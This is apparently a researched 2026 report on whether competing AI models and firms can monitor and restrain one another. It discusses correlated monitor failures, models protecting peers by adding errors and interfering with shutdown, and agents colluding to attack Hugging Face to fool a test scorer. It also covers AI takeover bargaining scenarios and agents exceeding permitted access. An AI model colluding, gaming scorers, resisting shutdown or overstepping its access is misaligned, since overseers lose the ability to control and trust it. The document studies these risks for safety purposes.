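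These figures describe which wrong answer two failing models choose. How often all the models fail on the same problem matters more for monitoring. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the leading models of mid-2026. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the share Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

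Chen also proves that comparing models two at a time can't show how often they all fail together. For example, three monitors might each miss ten of 100 problems, with every pair sharing two misses. If every pair shares the same two, all three monitors miss those problems, but if each pair shares a different two, every problem is caught by at least one monitor. Pairwise comparisons look identical in both cases, so anyone who relies on several monitors should test the whole group together.

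Chen's estimate depends on just 17 problems out of 330, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail at once. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a different test, where 15 small models estimated quantities. The models tended to make errors in the same direction on the same questions, and models from one family were not clearly more alike than the rest. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the key's answers, but removing those questions made little difference to the shared error.

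Rival models still catch some of each other's mistakes. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculations and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between which problems different models got right. If two monitors each missed 10% of problems and their errors were correlated to that degree, 4% to 7% of problems would get past both. That is better than one monitor alone but much worse than the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

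Studies of software and medicine show similar limits. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) had twelve models write programs and took majority votes on their output. Mixing models worked better than using several programs from one model, but voting gave less than half the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested panels of three models on medical questions. Many of the panels' most dangerous errors were unanimous, so a doctor could not have relied on agreement as a sign of safety.

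*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that mixing models cannot correct faulty instructions, because every model that follows them will be wrong in the same way. For instance, monitors told to look for stolen money might all ignore an AI that was quietly gaining control of a company's computers.

Majority voting is also a poor way to use guards, since one alarm is enough to start an investigation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If the models were guards and any one of them could raise the alarm, they would catch far more than they would by voting.

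Using more monitors would also produce more false alarms. If 15 monitors each independently had a 1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest AI, 14% of honest AIs would face an accusation. People would then have to decide which accusations to believe, and asking another AI may not settle the matter. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct, and underrated more accurate models. A trailing company's AI might similarly misjudge the leading company's AI.

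### Whether a monitor would report what it noticed

Shared mistakes on quizzes are weak evidence of whether AIs would cover for one another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested this more directly, using models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. All the models showed some tendency to protect another model without being asked. Their methods included deliberately adding errors to their answers and interfering with a shutdown.

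According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models may be copying human behavior from their training data or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If the tendency comes from the training data, competing developers' models would probably share it, since they all learn from much of the same human writing. But the finding is a serious problem for using rival AIs as monitors only if models also protect a competitor's AI when they could gain by reporting it.

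According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving in other ways, across all the major AI companies. This weakens the hope that one developer's AI will be trustworthy when another's isn't. It doesn't show that the AIs would work together, since each could misbehave separately.

### Deals with one another or with people

Lukas Finnveden and Tom Davidson debated whom misaligned AIs would side with if they were free to choose. Finnveden expects that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no trustworthy one, they would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make deals with people instead, since even one that did could expose all the others. GideonF, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, imagined three AIs that would each get a third of everything if they won. People might offer one of them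 80% to help defeat the other two.

Finnveden supports offering such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that are far smarter than people, widely deployed and eager for resources. He thinks the AIs would probably find a way to communicate with one another. Davidson agrees, but he notes that people can talk to the AIs too, so he doesn't think communication alone would give the plotters an advantage.

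Davidson and Finnveden disagree more about whose promises an AI would believe. Davidson thinks people have an advantage because they can use courts and other legal institutions, which they intend to preserve. AIs plotting a takeover would be breaking the law and lying to seize power, which would make their promises to each other less believable. He compares them to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another once they have destroyed the rule of law. Finnveden replies that AIs wouldn't have to trust each other's promises if they could arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. This is like the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation lasts if a player who is betrayed can still retaliate.

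Legal institutions would help only if they protected AIs. Finnveden thinks a few individuals couldn't give an AI rights that later governments would be unlikely to reverse, so any substantial deal would probably need a government's support, though an AI satisfied with a modest amount might accept a large bitcoin wallet. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, raised the opposite problem, that people couldn't make a superintelligence keep its side of the deal. It could betray them once it no longer needed them, and they couldn't trust any tool it gave them for checking its honesty.

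Finnveden also thinks that even if offering an AI a large share of all future resources would prevent a takeover, people would probably fail to offer it, and that giving up so much would be a serious loss in itself. Davidson replied that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement. He also thinks a small share might be enough if each additional unit of resources is worth less to the AI than the one before.

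An example with invented numbers shows how these points interact. Suppose three AIs plan to split everything equally, and one of them thinks the plot has a 60% chance of success. It gets nothing if the plot fails, or if it sides with people and they break their promise to give it a share. The table gives the smallest promised share that would make it side with people.

| How the AI values resources | If it fully trusts people's promise | If it thinks the promise has a 50% chance of being kept |
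| --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to the amount | 20% | 40% |
| By the square root of the amount | 12% | 48% |
| By the fourth root of the amount | 4% | 69% |

If each additional gain matters much less to an AI than the last, a small payment can win it over when it trusts people, but a large one is needed when it trusts the plot more. Such an AI cares mostly about getting something, so it will choose whichever side seems more reliable, and a bigger offer does little to make up for doubts that people will honor it. Davidson's argument about small payments therefore depends on his argument about institutions, and people would have to establish a record of keeping promises to AIs before they needed one.

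An informer is also useless if people can't tell whether it is telling the truth. Suppose two AIs accuse each other of sabotaging a power station's software. Davidson thinks there might be strong evidence that people could understand, such as a record of one AI trying to copy itself to outside computers, or experiments showing that it had hidden an answer it knew. He also hopes it would help to have AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. Finnveden thinks debate would probably stop working once AIs became capable enough, because the judge may not have access to crucial information, or an AI may present an argument so tangled that nobody can find the flaw.

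Davidson conceded that misaligned AIs might pursue only plots too complicated for another AI to explain to people, though ruling out simpler plots would still help somewhat. He also accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, while people might not. His case is therefore stronger for AIs only somewhat more capable than people, when human investigators can still check the evidence.

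### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks worked together to attack Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately began communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

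OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never joined the group. But of the 533 that had been in it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. They divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others. They sometimes ignored agreed rules or got in one another's way, but the case still supports Finnveden's expectation that AIs would find ways to communicate.

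However, these agents weren't rivals. All or nearly all were OpenAI models, about 95% of them copies of one internal model and about 5% copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle, and one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. The attack is strong evidence that a developer shouldn't rely on copies of a model to restrain one another, but much weaker evidence about AIs that come from competing companies and have conflicting goals.

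METR found no agent that alerted a person, and its search of about 1,300 transcripts found at most six that considered doing so. Some thought that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. At least one agent recognized the activity as malicious and refused to join. The attack didn't test Davidson's proposal, because nobody had offered these agents a reward for informing. But it does suggest that AIs need a clear way to report misconduct.

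The transcripts in the investigation were too long for people to read in the time available, so METR analyzed them with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent under review, and in one case did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific evidence that the model lied, but couldn't rule that out. Giving the same transcripts to several competing developers' models, and having people check a sample, would show whether a rival model reviews an agent better than a copy of the agent's own model does.

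## Whether competing firms restrain one another and leave people in control

If a rival's AI reports that a company's AI is hiding something, the company has to stop and investigate, and its competitors may not wait. Under that pressure, a balance of power could last for years without any firm or state winning, while all of them took more risks or handed more decisions to machines.

### Trading safety for speed

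*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this pressure with a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

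Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Teams' abilities are random and spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the full gap in ability between the worst possible team and the best. If μ is 10, it helps only as much as a tenth of that gap, so skill matters much more than recklessness.

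How much safety the teams keep depends on what they know. Suppose no team knows any team's ability, including its own. With n equally cautious teams, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/μ. But it also loses ε/n, because it already had a 1/n chance of winning and its AI would now be riskier. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

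If every team knows every team's ability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. When the leader works at safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to s − Δ to catch up. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Catching up is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to catch up. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, that level is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance that the leader's AI causes a disaster.

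In an intermediate case, each team knows only its own ability. Strong teams are then fairly careful, while weak ones take more risks. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with maximum enmity (e = 1).

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster: 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
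| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

When all teams know one another's skill, adding teams always raises the danger, because it leaves the leader less far ahead. Adding teams helps only if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Extra teams help in that case because only weak teams gamble, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

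Knowing rivals' abilities also usually raises the risk of disaster, except when μ and enmity are both low. For example, if both are 0.5, two teams that know each other's abilities cause a disaster 67% of the time, compared with 78% if each knows only its own.

This is awkward for people who want many actors and a lot of openness. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and say it can be safer for teams to keep their abilities secret, although they admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The AI companies of 2026 are probably closest to the bottom row of the table, since public benchmarks rank their products within days of release.

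But the model assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome, which rules out the future Buterin hopes for. If second place is still worth having, e is lower and teams can take more precautions. The model also has a single round, no regulators, and no way to make agreements, whereas patient players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could keep their promises. Some of its other assumptions are too optimistic. For example, it counts only the winner's precautions, although in a world of comparable AIs a trailing company's system could do the damage. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, but its explanation of why a company with a small lead could lose a lot by being cautious still applies.

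### An economy that stops needing people

In the race model, a disaster comes from a particular team's AI. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) presents stories in which humanity dies out and nobody in particular is to blame. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, calls most of them versions of the "production web".

The first begins with software that helps managers by reading a company's accounts and messages and recommending more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so almost every industry adopts it.

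The most automated companies then start trading mainly with one another. Together they mine materials, construct buildings, generate electricity and run factories that can make almost anything, so they no longer need outside suppliers. One company develops an AI engineer that improves the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

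Customers are delighted at first, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the record of their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy. The courts can't help much either, because consumers aren't worse off by the standards of competition law.

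By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can't survive.

In one of Critch's retellings of the story, the banks automate as well, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries relax these rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax theirs or lose importance. A balance among states makes this worse, because no government can resist the pressure alone.

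He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, shutting down one company or fixing one AI might not change the result. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure and find ways for companies to cooperate, as well as make each AI safer.

One reader who admires the post still doubts that economies are so efficient. Large companies can survive for a long time without making the best choice, and customers may object to an automated company. Other commenters asked why the owners would lose control at all, since an AI loyal to its company's shareholders would warn them and wouldn't let them suffocate. Critch answered that boards would tell their AIs to stop checking in, because meetings were making their companies slower than their rivals. His critics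 replied that an AI that keeps board members content while working toward their deaths has an ordinary alignment failure.

Much of this dispute is about how much human control would slow a company's growth. Suppose a company reinvests 95% of its income and spends the rest on people, while its rivals reinvest 99%, and each grows in proportion to what it reinvests. By the time the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, the first company has grown about 6,900-fold and is still a major force. But if waiting for human approval cut its growth rate to half its rivals' rate, it would have grown only 100-fold. Sharing income with people could therefore slow a company only slightly, even if letting them make the decisions would slow it a lot. Companies that only shared their income would keep people alive without leaving them in charge.

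### Losing influence without an attack

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument that doesn't depend on an AI betraying anyone. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. The need for work is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

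In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, a share that has hardly changed in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A shop sells coffee because customers have money, and most of them have it because somebody needs their labor. If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, that money will stop going to workers unless governments redistribute it. Strikes will then put little pressure on employers, and companies that insist on close human oversight will fall behind their competitors.

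People may also stop preparing to take part. A student who expects AI to do all accounting within five years has little reason to study it, and an accounting firm has little reason to train her. Soon fewer people can check the AI's work, which makes it more tempting to stop checking.

This may not feel like a decline. Suppose people receive $80 of every $100 an economy produces. If output then grows to $1,000 and they receive $160, they are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 80% to 16%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse version, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

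Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that left everyone unable to work would ruin the community that held it, so such beliefs didn't spread far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises this point in particular. Once machines do the work, a community could stay fed even if its stories, news and even companionship came from AI and served its members badly.

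Governments need people to pay taxes, and most also need them to serve as officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to states that depend on oil revenue, such as Venezuela and Saudi Arabia. Its claim that most people in these countries are extremely poor is wrong for Saudi Arabia, but Saudi citizens do have little say in how they are governed. Norway is also rich in oil and remains democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Norway's example supports the paper's advice to tax AI before governments stop needing their citizens.

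The three systems could also weaken one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more workers. All of this could happen even in a country with ten equally strong AI companies, and competition among them would probably speed it up.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that handing tasks to AI becomes an existential danger when people permanently lose any realistic way to take their influence back. A city that lets AI run its buses can hire dispatchers again next year. If AI also ran the police, the banks and the elections office, residents might vote for a change and find nobody able to carry it out.

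### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories like these include every feedback that makes things worse but leave out society's response and anything else that would slow things down. People might form movements, elect governments hostile to AI or refuse to use it, and countries would adopt it at different speeds. He expects serious conflict, possibly well before AI is powerful enough to replace everyone, because people react to what they think is coming.

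This is a good objection to treating the decline as automatic. It gives less reason to expect a good outcome, since conflict can also end badly, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why resistance might fail. A general strike works when the economy needs the strikers. People would therefore have to resist while they were still useful, but AI would be making many of them richer at that time.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, answers that the remedy is political, because humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But people can keep a legal right without having the power to use it. The British monarch, for example, has to approve every law but hasn't refused one since 1708. Voters could end up in the same position if officials relied on AI for every draft and forecast.

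### An AI representative for everyone

The most specific reply is that people could have capable AIs of their own. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, thinks most of the concern would disappear if everyone had a competitive, loyal AI representative early enough. It could invest a person's savings as skillfully as a large fund. It could also warn shareholders that they were losing control of a company, or voters that an election was about to stop mattering.

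*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a modest version, in which a person's AI could attend a city council meeting about a road outside her house and speak for her while she is at work. The AI resembles the agents that Krier wants for bargaining, but it would influence the law instead of getting around it.

Greenblatt doubts that small local models could compete with big companies' models, and he thinks it would be very dangerous to force companies to publish their most powerful ones. He would instead require the companies to let outsiders retrain their models without receiving a copy. Many firms could then compete to offer the most loyal version, and the AI company would still earn money from each use. Safeguards against biological weapons would have to stay in place. This is a clever way to spread power without releasing the weights, although the company could still cut off access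 unless the law prevented it.

Jan Kulveit supports AI representatives but doesn't think they would solve the problem. Kulveit (2025) points out in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that corporations and governments would have representatives too, and could pay for stronger ones. A person who sues a huge company today faces better lawyers, but they are still human, and she may outthink them. A cheap AI would be much less likely to beat the best one running on an enormous budget. A company's AIs could also share all their information and follow one plan, while a million citizens' AIs would pursue different goals. Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state whose purpose is to keep its citizens powerful.

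Commenters on Greenblatt's proposal raised a problem of timing. While AI is still fairly weak, the results depend on the skill of the person using it, which favors companies and officials. By the time AI is strong enough that the user's skill doesn't matter, most people may already have lost their economic value. One commenter asked what an AI could do for a laborer who had lost his job to robots and had nothing left to offer.

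AI representatives can protect only the bargaining power that people already have. An AI can stop a shareholder from being cheated or help a group of voters use their votes well, but it can't get a good price for labor that nobody wants to buy. The reply is therefore convincing for people who own assets or can vote in a working democracy, and much weaker for everyone else. It works for most people only if they are given shares, income rights or secure political rights before their work loses its value.

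Another commenter thought the pessimists were wrong to treat "the powers that be" as a single group. Parties, companies and agencies disagree about almost everything, and if several had strong AI, some would defend ordinary people for their own reasons. This is the hope behind a balanced future. It has some historical support, since rival politicians have often extended the vote to win new supporters, but they did so when the new voters could be useful to them.

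### How AI companies behaved in 2026

The clearest case of competition weakening restraint came in February, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models require. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, according to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model's prediction that a leader's safety can be no higher than Δ/e when it knows its rivals' abilities. The change has a defensible reason, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful one go first, but if every company in a close race follows the same rule, none of them will stop.

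Companies did stop several times that year, mostly because of their own accidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after disclosing that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. In September OpenAI paused more widely. News agencies gave two different accounts of the cause, but in both, OpenAI's own agents had gone where they weren't allowed. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

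These pauses count against the bleakest reading of the race model, since OpenAI stopped work while close competitors carried on. OpenAI's incidents had also brought a Senate investigation. The model leaves out accidents that fall far short of destroying the world but can still badly hurt a company. But rivals don't seem to have caused any of the pauses, so the pauses are weak evidence that firms check one another.

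Staff put some pressure on the companies too. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill everyone. It is unclear whether this changed any company's decisions.

Competition between AI companies has encouraged restraint at least once. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that "Dario is right", while Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down.

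Essays are easy to write, and so are letters such as the similarly titled "Pacing the Frontier" (2026). OpenAI's promise is more interesting because it is specific and followed a competitor's. It is still the least demanding of Amodei's steps, and evaluators, like other auditors, can't make a company stop. But they could help with the information problem in the race model by confirming that a rival is taking precautions without revealing how capable its AI is.

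The race model also suggests why a company might welcome rules that it wouldn't adopt alone. If every team has to work at full safety, the most able team still wins and nobody risks a disaster. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation three days before Amodei's essay appeared.

The American government chose a voluntary arrangement. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

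Each company agreed to monitor its models in training and in use, including for unintended hacking. It also agreed to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator review it, and an independent board committee oversee fixes. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing, although the companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different tests. None of the four commitments limits how fast the companies may develop AI, and no Chinese company signed.

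By December 2026, the pauses were the only part of this record that companies had clearly carried out, and they were short. AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on December 1, so a stronger successor was ready about two months after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. None of the accord's signers seems to have published an outside audit under it, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have released findings from embedded evaluators. Audits take time, so two or three months without published results doesn't mean the companies have broken their word. The government's new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.
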